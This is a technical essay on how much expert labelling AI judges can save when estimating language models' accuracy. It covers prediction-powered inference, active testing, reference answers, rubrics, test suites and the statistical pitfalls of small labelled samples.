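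*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the same weakness more generally, noting that active inference can give noisy estimates and wide intervals when the uncertainty scores are poor. One cause is a mismatch between the predictor's training data and the test data. An evaluator faces this mismatch whenever a new model behaves differently from the models she used to tune the labelling rule.

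She could measure the error rates in a pilot. But 50 random labels include about 41 passes, and there is a 60% chance that none of those is wrong. If she took that result at face value, she would conclude that passes need no further labels. She can avoid this by setting a minimum share of labels for passes.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of estimating, from few labels, how closely a judge's scores track human scores. The method draws 20 random candidate subsets and has people annotate only the one on which the judge's correlation with other AI judges is closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 datasets, its average error was 18.7% lower than that of a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer annotations to reach the same accuracy. However, the method does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, and a single correlation does not measure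 how many of the outputs the judge passed are wrong.

### Errors that the judge misses

Few passes are wrong, but each wrong one that experts find lowers the estimated score substantially. With 200 labels on passes, they find two or three on average, and each lowers the estimate by 0.41 points. In about 9% of samples they find none. The estimate then counts every pass as right, and the usual standard error formula gives that group zero variance. However, finding no errors in 200 passes shows only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of passes are wrong, so the estimate could still be up to about 1.2 points too high.

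Smaller budgets make this more likely. By the formula, 144 well-chosen labels match 400 labels without a judge, but only 72 of them are on passes, and there is a 41% chance that none of those 72 passes is wrong. For a model that is right 99% of the time, even 200 labels on passes would contain no errors in about four samples out of five. A τ of 2.78 still correctly describes the average squared error, but standard confidence intervals are unreliable when the sample contains so few errors.

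Mistakes by the experts have a similar effect. If they mislabel one output in a hundred, then among every 820 outputs the judge passes, about eight correct ones are labelled wrong, in addition to the ten that really are wrong. The best τ in the running example falls from 2.78 to 2.18, compared with a fall from 1.64 to 1.54 under random labelling. The judge cannot predict these mistakes, and those on passed outputs carry a high weight.

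Doubtful outputs may also take longer to grade. If a fail takes an expert twice as long as a pass, the best split reduces expert time by a factor of 2.25 instead of 2.78, which is still more than the 1.64 from random labelling.

### Measured gains

Evaluators can choose items using the model's own confidence, a second model's predictions, or earlier models' results. The gain depends heavily on how well each source shows where the errors are.

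In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models how sure they were of their answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and grouped the answers into strata by stated confidence. Stated confidence was often far from accuracy, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the strata only need to separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones. For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, they simulated 5,000 audits of 200 labels each.

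| Labels per stratum | Typical error | Approximate τ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 4.56 points | 0.4 |
| Proportional to size | 2.46 points | 1.3 |
| Neyman, using the true variances | 2.41 points | 1.35 |

The τ values compare these errors with the 2.8 points that the standard formula gives for 200 random labels. Neyman's split barely improved on the proportional one, even though Choi and colleagues calculated it from the complete answer key. The mix of answers evidently did not vary enough between confidence levels for it to help more. Labeling equal numbers from each stratum did much worse than ignoring confidence, because most answers fell into a few large strata that then got too few labels.

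Active testing uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the labels. Evaluators then choose items to label with probability proportional to the loss they expect the target model to have on each, and reweight the results. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. To save computation, they gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it as labels came in.

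Across datasets, target models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median squared error was 32% lower than with random labelling, a τ of about 1.5. Typical reductions were 25–50%, and the largest was 80%, a τ of 5. The experiments estimated average log loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, rather than a pass rate. The estimator uses the surrogate only to choose and weight the items, so the gain comes entirely from the choice. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for the model ten times its size, which is encouraging for evaluators whose judge is weaker than the model under test.

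Active testing did badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model was both the surrogate and the target on a sentiment dataset. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to many wrong labels in the dataset. A plausible explanation is that a wrong label on an item that is easy for both models looks like a large error, which then gets a high weight because the item had a low chance of selection.

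Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can use over 80% fewer labels than a random sample without machine learning, which means a τ above 5. They tested it on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, but not on grading an AI model's answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues did test AI ratings in their work on cost-optimal evaluation. They found the largest savings on tasks where items varied a lot in difficulty, but warn that the method performs worse when it starts without data on the judge's errors and when the judge's uncertainty estimates are poor.

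The largest gains in AI evaluation come from using earlier models' results. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, collected the question-by-question results of 4,400 models from a public leaderboard. They used the older half as historical data and evaluated the newer half. They learned from the historical data a short list of numbers for each question, describing the abilities it calls for, and a corresponding list for each model. The match between the two lists gives the chance that the model answers the question correctly.

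For a new model, the method starts from the average abilities of the old models and updates them after every answer. Early on, it favours questions that reveal most about the new model's abilities, and later it favours questions whose outcome is hard to predict. Every question always has some chance of selection, and Wu and colleagues weight by the inverse of that chance, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the description of abilities is wrong.

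With a complete history, the method matched the precision of four to five times as many randomly chosen questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 chosen questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones did, and the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. The method was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best simpler method, even though Wu and colleagues picked the simpler one after seeing the test results.

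These gains do not contradict Dorner and colleagues' limit, because the method uses no AI judge and relies on information about individual questions, which their theorem leaves out. The history for MMLU-Pro contains about 26 million graded answers. Grading them with an answer key costs almost nothing, but no one could afford to have experts grade that many. When only 0.1% of the history was available, the advantage over simpler methods was modest and disappeared at the two largest budgets. Wu and colleagues also applied what they had learned from MMLU-Pro to a benchmark with no history of its own, where the gain was at most a factor of 1.32.

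### Splitting MMLU by subject

In stratified PPI, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, the evaluator divides the items into strata, corrects the AI judge's bias separately within each one, and collects more expert labels in strata where the judge is less reliable. Dorner and colleagues include their study in a group of PPI studies in which the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

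They also consider whether stratification could get round their limit. A judge that is weaker than the model overall might be stronger in some subjects, and there τ could exceed 2. They calculated the best possible τ separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, τ was higher in most subjects than for the benchmark as a whole, but it stayed below 2 in all 57. Even when the stronger models judged GPT-4, τ exceeded 2 in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

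This is good evidence that splitting items by topic won't make up for a weak judge. But the strata grouped items by subject rather than by the judge's verdict, and the calculation assumes random labelling within each subject. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem on unbiased estimators still applies within each stratum. This is also true when the strata are verdicts, but it doesn't limit the total savings in labels. All the outputs in a stratum then have the same verdict, so the judge saves no labels within it, and the whole gain comes from how the evaluator divides labels between strata.

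Choosing by verdict might not have helped much on MMLU either. In the earlier multiple-choice example, where the judge passed the 60 wrong answers it shared with the model, Neyman's split raises τ only from 1.39 to 1.50. If the judge passes every wrong answer, as in the yes-or-no example with an 80% judge and a 90% model, τ rises from 1.01 to 1.125. The wrong answers are then mixed in with many right ones that received the same verdict, so experts have no better way to find them than drawing passes at random.

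## The case that checking an answer is easier than producing it

When a judge grades a multiple-choice answer by working out its own, it can't catch mistakes it shares with the model. On other tasks, a judge can check an answer without producing one. To grade a completed Sudoku, it only has to confirm that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, which it may be able to do even if it can't solve the puzzle.

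Such a judge can exceed the factor-of-two limit, because Dorner and colleagues' condition compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's true score and doesn't depend on the judge's own skill at the task. Suppose a judge can solve only 30% of puzzles but grades 98% of right grids and 98% of wrong grids correctly. On a model that solves 90% of the puzzles, its τ is 5.2, so about 77 labels with the judge are as useful as 400 without it. The limit of 2/ε still applies, so a judge that makes half as many errors as the model has a τ of at most 4.

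### Effort and accuracy

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. He also gives exceptions, such as checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or test cases in advance.

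Most of Wei's examples are about how much effort checking takes, whereas τ depends on how accurate it is. A check that takes less work leaves fewer chances for mistakes, but it can still be unreliable.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models write 128 answers to each question, had a model score them, and kept only those with high scores. They then measured the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

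Any judge that does better than chance produces a positive gap when it filters a model's outputs, so a positive gap is much weaker evidence than an evaluator needs. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.6 and the model is 90% accurate, keeping only the outputs the judge passes raises accuracy to 93%, a gap of three points. Yet the judge reduces the number of labels needed by only about 1.5%.

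Even so, Song and colleagues often found no gap. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 9% of the puzzles. Filtering out the grids it judged wrong raised this to about 26%, so most of the grids it kept were still wrong, even though a person can easily check a 4-by-4 grid. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning to follow the rules, and had probably seen less Sudoku checking than maths checking in training. These were 2024 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so current judges may do far better.

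On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model. A model that doesn't know the answer has little to check it against. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap that changed with training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the training text. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. With enough training, the gap closed for most of them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar progression across real facts, from lottery numbers, which few pages repeat, to share prices, which many repeat.

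A judge could therefore have an advantage on facts that it has partly learned. But the researchers supplied the wrong candidates in these tests, and a judge may find it harder to reject the mistakes that a strong model actually makes. Davidson and colleagues also changed some facts and retrained the models on them. The retrained models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge retrained this way would accept outdated answers from the model it was grading.

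### Reference answers

The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with a check, such as a coding task with test cases, from those that require privileged information to check, such as the known answer to a competition problem. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed giving the judge this information, a method they called reference-guided grading. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly still judged answers to it accurately when given the reference answer.

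In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. Their test set has 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written by AI models, and at least two people checked every label. They gave the same judges the same answers with and without the reference. The table adds the τ that each judge would have on a model that is right 90% of the time, assuming the judge grades right and wrong answers equally well.

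| Judge | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference | τ without | τ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | 1.18 | 2.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 1.12 | 1.29 |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was more accurate with a reference than the 235-billion-parameter one was without it. This supports the claim that a weak model can accurately judge answers it could not have produced.

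The τ values are much less certain than the accuracies, because Yan and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity separately. On a model that is 90% accurate, Qwen3-32B's τ with a reference would be 2.1 if all its errors were correct answers it marked wrong, and 10.8 if they were all wrong answers it marked correct. The answers also came from 22 models of varying strength, and a strong model's mistakes may be harder to catch. The set leaves out proofs and open-ended questions, where a judge can't simply compare final answers.

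Matching an answer to a reference still takes some understanding. A rule-based program for comparing mathematical answers got only 67% right on the same set. The AI judges tended to make mistakes when an answer listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified.

Reference answers still take expert work, though. When the answer is short, anyone who has the reference can label an output in seconds, so the reference is in effect the ground-truth label. If an evaluator needs 400 labels for one model and has experts write 400 reference answers instead, she saves no expert time when a reference takes as long to write as a label. She also can't reduce the noise by adding outputs from 20,000 more questions, because the judge would need a reference for each of those too.

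Reference answers reduce labeling from the second model onward, because each one can be reused. Evaluating 20 models on the same 400 questions takes 400 reference answers instead of 8,000 labels. The evaluator still has to correct the judge's errors in matching answers to references. A judge with Qwen3-32B's accuracy would score a model that is right 90% of the time at 86.6%, if the judge was equally accurate on right and wrong answers. But people can find these errors by comparing answers with the references, which is usually far quicker than solving the questions. For *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), 11 people made 3,212 such comparisons and agreed with an AI model's reference-based labels 97.5% of the time.

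*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution without such grounding. Some of the evidence for AI judges is that their judgments correlate strongly with people's preferences about style, which doesn't show how well they do when correctness matters more.

### Test suites and proof checkers

Cunningham (2025) points out in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with Lean, a formal proof checker, and programmers check AI-written code with unit tests. Neither method requires an AI judge.

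If a proof checker's verdict is the ground-truth label, no expert has to label anything. An evaluator can check 20,000 proofs and estimate a 90% score with a standard error of 0.2 points. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but only once per problem.

Tests are less conclusive, since a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and catches 80% of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time then appears to score 92%, and experts must label some programs to correct this estimate. The suite is still an excellent judge, with a τ of 4.6. For a model that is right 99% of the time, τ is slightly higher, at 5.0, because the suite errs only by passing wrong programs, and a better model writes fewer of those.

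Cunningham predicts that machine verification will spread to the rest of knowledge work, and that documents will carry a checklist filled in by several AI models. His sample checklist covers whether the factual claims are accurate and whether the central idea is novel. A proof checker can't settle either question, so the answers would be AI judgments, and evaluators would need ground-truth labels to measure how often they are wrong.

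### Rubrics

For open-ended work, experts can write a rubric that lists what a good output must contain. The judge then answers many narrow questions instead of one broad one, as the PaperBench judge does. Experts write the rubric once per task and reuse it for every model.

A rubric saves less labeling work than a short reference answer because it doesn't determine the label by itself. Someone still has to read a legal memo, for example, to decide whether it meets each criterion. The evaluator therefore pays for rubrics on all the tasks and for expert labels on some of the outputs.

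Suppose she has rubrics for 1,000 tasks, and that with them the judge correctly grades 95.8% of right outputs and 95.8% of wrong ones, matching Qwen3-32B's accuracy with a reference answer. This accuracy is an assumption, since rubrics leave more room for interpretation than reference answers do. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 188 labels combined with the judge's verdicts on the other 812 outputs give the same precision as 400 labels alone, which saves 212 labels per model. If writing a rubric takes as long as grading one output, the 1,000 rubrics save more time than they take to write once she has evaluated five models. If writing a rubric takes four times as long, she needs to evaluate 19.

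An evaluator who tests one new model on fresh tasks would do better to spend the experts' time on labels than on rubrics. The case for rubrics is strongest for a benchmark used to test many models over several years, provided the tasks don't leak into training data or become too easy.

### Tools and extra time

A judge can also become more accurate without any new expert work if it runs code, searches the web or reasons for longer before it decides. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations where reading the output isn't enough. The decisive evidence may be outside the text, as when an AI agent claims to have edited a file and the judge has to open the file to check. Or the judge may not know a relevant fact, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information. In the second case, the judge uses a reference that experts have already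 written for another purpose, so the evaluator gets it at almost no cost.

The measured gains from letting judges use tools or several rounds of checking are uneven. You et al. compared five such judges with three that only reason about the text, on three test sets where the judges chose the better of two answers. The table shows the most accurate judge of each kind, with the τ that its accuracy implies if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second.

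| Test set | Best judge with tools or repeated checks | Best judge that only reasons | τ with | τ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 86.0% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 73.9% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 67.7% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All three results in the second column come from TIR-Judge, a system that mixes reasoning with tool calls. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer, the other four systems scored between 45% and 52%, about chance. Tools evidently don't help a judge that uses them badly. However, most of these systems are built on models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the underlying models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

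You et al. add that fixed pairs of answers only partly test whether a judge can find missing evidence. A test that required the judge to inspect files or run an agent's code could show a larger benefit.

There is somewhat better evidence that extra thinking helps, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) states this conclusion in its title. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on how hard the case is. With references, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was 95.2% accurate on their main test set, barely ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 94.8%. On a harder set, which they built from answers that had split five good judges three to two, R1 scored 86.6% and V3 79.7%.

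### A shrinking margin for error

The main objection is that a judge has to make fewer errors than the model it evaluates, and models make fewer errors as they improve. A judge that is wrong on 5% of outputs makes half as many errors as a model with 90% accuracy, but five times as many as a model with 99% accuracy. If Qwen3-32B, when given reference answers, kept the same accuracy on right answers and the same accuracy on wrong answers, its τ would fall from 2.9 on the 90% model to 1.2 on the 99% model.

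The two kinds of judge error matter very differently here. If *f* is the share of right outputs that the judge fails, its errors relative to the model's are

ε = (1 − *q*) + *f* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

As the model improves, the second term grows but the first, for wrong outputs that the judge passes, doesn't. The second grows because *b*/(1 − *b*) is 9 for a model that is 90% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong outputs and must make half as many errors as the model. It can fail at most 4.4% of right outputs from the 90% model, but only 0.4% from the 99% model. The test suite described above avoids this problem because it never fails a right program.

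Song and colleagues found that wrong answers also get harder to catch as the model writing them gets stronger. The gap shrank while the verifier stayed the same, and they warn that a smaller model checking a larger one may produce no gap at all. The first term could therefore grow too, if judges accept more of a strong model's mistakes.

Defenders of the view can reply that judges improve too. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers to maths problems and measured the gap as a share of the largest possible improvement. With some ways of checking, this share rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model, so checking at least kept pace with answering.

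But rejecting correct answers barely lowers a judge's score on this measure, because the answers it accepts can still be very accurate. The judge from the running example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, would achieve 89% of the possible improvement on a model that is 99% accurate, but its τ there is only 1.07. A rising relative gap is therefore weak evidence that judges will keep saving labels on the strongest models.

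Specialised judges, which Dorner and colleagues allow as an exception to their limit, offer a stronger reply. On Yan and colleagues' harder set, 71% of the answers are wrong, so a judge that marked every answer as wrong would be 71% accurate. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, was 73% accurate. CompassVerifier-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with references, scored 85%, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 88%. These judges still need someone to write the reference answers.

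Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he observes that AI has solved most of the easily verified benchmarks proposed so far. If he is right, models will improve fastest where answer keys, tests and proof checkers already make labels easy to get. Evaluators will then need expert labels mostly for work that lacks such checks, such as legal memos and patient summaries, where a judge's advantage has to come from rubrics, tools or extra time.

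## How much labelling AI judges save in practice

With random labelling and plenty of verdicts, the saving depends only on ρ, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the labels. Papers on AI judges often report an agreement rate instead. Some also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are enough to calculate ρ and τ when combined with the model's true score.

### Savings from recent judges

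Chen and colleagues give both rates for two judges that predicted human votes on Chatbot Arena. The label is 1 when the voter preferred Claude Opus 4 to its rival, so the true score is Claude's win rate, which was between 45% and 52% in all three match-ups. The first six rows of the table show the ρ and τ calculated from their figures. The next two rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the ninth comes from Boyeau and colleagues' ranking of 20 chatbots. The last row is based on the 66% agreement between OpenAI's automated grader and human experts on GDPval, assuming no ties and equal numbers of wins and losses. All τ values except the ninth assume unlimited judge verdicts.

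| Models evaluated | Judge | Labels | ρ | τ | Judge weaker than the models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 0.43 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 49 | 0.14 | 1.02 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 41 | 0.33 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 41 | 0.47 | 1.28 | No |
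| Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 0.14 | 1.02 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 49 | 0.14 | 1.02 | No |
| Alpaca-13B against other 2023 chatbots | Claude Opus 4.6 and six others | – | Below 0.71 | Below 2 | No |
| GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | GPT-4.1-mini | – | 0.71 or more at some win rates | 2 or more at some win rates | Probably not |
| 20 chatbots, ranked together | GPT-4o mini | Part of 16,000 | About 0.4 | 1.20–1.25 | Weaker than some |
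| AI work on GDPval | OpenAI's grader | – | 0.32 | 1.11 | Unclear |

Most of these savings are small. The largest among the six Claude match-ups is 22% of the labels, and three of the match-ups save only about 2%. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2, and only GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro match-up exceeds that threshold, with a ρ² of 0.22.

The six figures are also very imprecise, because Chen and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from only 41 to 49 votes. For GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro match-up, Youden's index is 0.46, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.73, so τ could be anywhere from 1.04 to 2.2. In the three rows with a τ of 1.02, the interval for Youden's index includes zero, so those judges may have been no better than chance. The table is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o mini judges the Gemini 2.5 Flash match-up better than GPT-5.2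 does.

Lee and colleagues measured seven judges (three Claude models, three versions of GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash) on comparisons between Alpaca-13B, a small 2023 chatbot, and five other chatbots of that time. The Rogan–Gladen correction beats labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. None of the seven judges met that condition at any win rate, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer.

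GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots, but not on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues explain that a judge can have higher sensitivity and specificity on an easier task. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge's correlation on one task will hold on another.

### How voters' disagreements limit the saving

All seven judges in the Alpaca-13B comparison are much stronger than the chatbots they judged. Their τ still stayed below 2, so the judges' weakness relative to the model can't explain the low values. The ceiling that Chaganty and colleagues described is a more likely cause, because each label is a single vote and voters often disagree.

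The ceiling depends on how often two voters agree. Suppose they agree on 80% of comparisons, and wins and losses are equally common. The correlation between their votes is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is also the share of the variance in votes that comes from differences between comparisons rather than between voters. Even a judge that output the exact fraction of voters preferring each answer would therefore have a ρ² of 0.6 and a τ of 2.5.

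| How often two raters agree | Highest possible ρ² | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 71% | 0.42 | 1.7 |

If two raters agree less than 75% of the time, no judge can save half the labels. The last row uses the rate at which GDPval's experts agreed with one another. OpenAI's grader has a τ of about 1.1 there, so a better grader could save more, but at most 42% of the labels on these assumptions.

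Tasks with clear right answers don't have this ceiling, and the savings can be larger. The accuracies that Yan and colleagues measured for judges with reference answers implied a τ of up to 2.9. Most of the table is therefore useful for predicting savings when estimating human preferences, but of little use for predicting savings when grading proofs or code.

### Why the formula promises too much when labels are few

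The formula for τ takes the best weight for the verdicts as known, but evaluators have to estimate it from the labelled outputs. A standard regression result gives the cost of doing so. For normally distributed scores and unlimited verdicts, estimating the weight from *n* labels multiplies the variance by (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 3). The judge then reduces the noise only if

ρ² > 1/(*n* − 2).

With 400 labels, almost any correlation is enough for the judge to help. With 49, ρ² has to exceed 2.1%, and with 15 it has to exceed 7.7%. These thresholds are approximate because votes are not normally distributed. The three match-ups with a τ of 1.02 all have a ρ² just below the threshold for 49 labels, so the evaluator would probably have done as well by ignoring the judge.

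The weight matters less once the correlation is reasonably high. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) simulated studies with 20 to 100 labels and correlations of 0.5 to 0.9. Using the estimated weight instead of the best one changed the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the study's power) by at most three percentage points.

They found a larger problem in the estimated standard error. In one simulation with 20 labels and 500 further predictions, 30% of the true labels were positive and the predictions had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The formula overstated power by about 10%. They attribute this mainly to an unstable estimate of the noise.

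In that case, predictions and labels agree on all 20 items in 36% of samples (0.95 to the power of 20). The usual formula then estimates no prediction error, and the 95% interval extends about four points to each side when it should extend about ten. Samples with two or three disagreements give intervals that are too wide, which makes the study more likely to miss a real difference.

Strong models are also harder to evaluate because a small labelled sample may contain no wrong outputs. If a model is right 90% of the time, this happens in about one in five random samples of 15 outputs. The estimated covariance between labels and verdicts is then zero, so tuned PPI gives the judge no weight and estimates the model's accuracy at 100%, with a standard error of zero.

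Arawjo cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that PPI can do worse than ordinary inference when labels are very scarce. *evalstats*, Arawjo's software for analysing AI evaluations, therefore reports no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels. It also pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value and accounts for the weight's remaining uncertainty. Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials that varied judge bias, noise and sample size. The tests kept close to their stated false-positive rates when people labelled a random subset, and did worse when the subset was not random.

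The method for computing the interval also matters, because the correction depends on the small labelled sample. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. For paired pass-or-fail scores, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

In practice, intervals can be much wider than the formula predicts. For the Claude match-ups, with 41 to 49 votes and nine times as many further verdicts, the formula predicts 90% intervals about 21 to 24 points wide, but the tuned PPI intervals that Chen and colleagues report average 27 to 30 points. Estimating the weight should widen the intervals by only about 1%, so it can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues did not compute comparable intervals from the votes alone, which would have shown whether the judges helped at all.

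### The number of verdicts also matters

An evaluator can't always collect unlimited judge verdicts, because someone has to write the tasks. One of Arawjo's examples has 80 items per model, 25 of them labelled. If ρ² is 0.4, adding the judge's verdicts makes the 25 labels worth about 34. Even a perfect judge could only make them worth 80, by in effect labelling every item.

Chen, Guo and Li planned three biomedical studies in which the supply of predictions was also limited. They designed each one to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size.

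| Quantity | Predictor | ρ² | Further predictions | Labels alone | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | Identity of the donor | 0.14 | 500 | 785 | 740 |
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | Activity of 20 genes | 0.98 | 500 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | Age, weight and other traits | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
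| Share of skin images showing melanoma | Features of the image | Below 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

With a ρ² of 0.98 and unlimited predictions, 16 labels would have been enough for the cell types. The plan needs 306 labels because a near-perfect prediction provides about as much information as a label, and the study needs roughly 800 labels and predictions combined.

The melanoma study is the closest to grading a strong model, because only 1.8% of the images show melanoma, much as a strong model might get only 1.8% of its outputs wrong. Given one image with melanoma and one without, the classifier scored the melanoma image higher 83% of the time, which is fairly good by the usual measure. But it raised so many false alarms, relative to the few real cases, that it saved only 38 of 1,334 labels.

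### Planning a sample from a pilot

An evaluator who has an estimate of ρ can use Chen, Guo and Li's formula to calculate how many labels she needs. Suppose she wants to test whether a model with a true score near 90% differs from a fixed threshold, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.2 points. The standard error must then be at most 1.5 points, which is the gap divided by 2.8 (1.96 for the false-positive rate plus 0.84 for the power). The 400 labels in the running example give this precision.

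If *S* is the target standard error and *N* the number of further verdicts, the labels needed are

*n* = [*A* + √(*A*² + 4*S*²*N* Var(*s*)(1 − ρ²))] / (2*S*²), where *A* = Var(*s*) − *S*²*N*.

With very many verdicts, this reduces to 400 × (1 − ρ²) here.

She has experts label a random pilot of 50 outputs, and they find 45 right and 5 wrong. The judge passes 41 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. The correlation in this pilot is

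ρ = (41 × 4 − 4 × 1)/√(45 × 5 × 42 × 8) = 0.58.

With a label variance of 0.09 and 2,000 further verdicts, the formula gives 282 labels, which would save 118 of the 400. If the benchmark could supply only 300 further verdicts, she would need 337 labels.

The plan depends heavily on what the judge did with the five wrong outputs.

| Wrong outputs passed in the pilot | ρ | Labels needed with 2,000 verdicts |
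|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 0.71 | 218 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.58 | 282 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.44 | 334 |

A single different verdict would change the plan by 50 or 60 labels. The judge in the running example has a true correlation ρ of 0.62, which a pilot of 50 labels estimates with a standard error of about 0.14. Measuring ρ to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take around 400 labels, as many as the evaluator would have needed without a judge.

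Chen, Guo and Li avoided this problem by using large pilots. They used correlations from 748 people to plan a blood pressure study that needed 142. Few evaluators of AI models have that many spare labels. The pilot labels can still count towards the final total, because they came from a random sample. The evaluator could plan for a correlation near the low end of what the pilot allows, and recalculate once at a point fixed in advance. If she checked after every label and stopped as soon as the interval looked narrow enough, she would tend to stop when the data happened to underestimate the noise.

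### Which measurements would settle the size of the saving

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by publishing four counts for each judge and model: right outputs passed, right outputs failed, wrong outputs passed and wrong outputs failed. Anyone could then calculate ρ, a confidence interval for it, and τ.

Researchers sometimes already have more human labels than they use. Chen and colleagues had human votes on all 493 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they calculated the judges' error rates from a tenth of them. Using all the votes would have reduced the standard error of Youden's index for GPT-4o mini from about 0.13 to 0.04.

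The most useful new figures would come from frontier judges grading frontier models on work that experts have labelled. None of the studies in the first table combines all three. The newest judge in it, Claude Opus 4.6, graded chatbots from 2023, and the labels were votes by website visitors. If two experts independently labelled some of the outputs, researchers could also separate any shortfall caused by the judge from that caused by disagreement between experts.

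A large laboratory could afford such a study. If a judge's true ρ² is 0.6, and wins and losses are equally common, the study needs about 690 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge saves more than half the labels. At GDPval's rates, those 690 labels would cost roughly $59,000 for one judge and one model.

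## Whether a judge errs equally on every model it evaluates

An evaluator who measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them for 20 models can save far more labels than one who measures them again for each model. But reusing them is valid only if the judge errs at the same rates on all 20 models, and the evaluator can't check that with labels from only one model.

Judge error is differential if the judge's sensitivity or specificity depends on which model produced the output. A higher success rate doesn't by itself cause differential error, and the Rogan–Gladen correction accounts exactly for differences in success rate.

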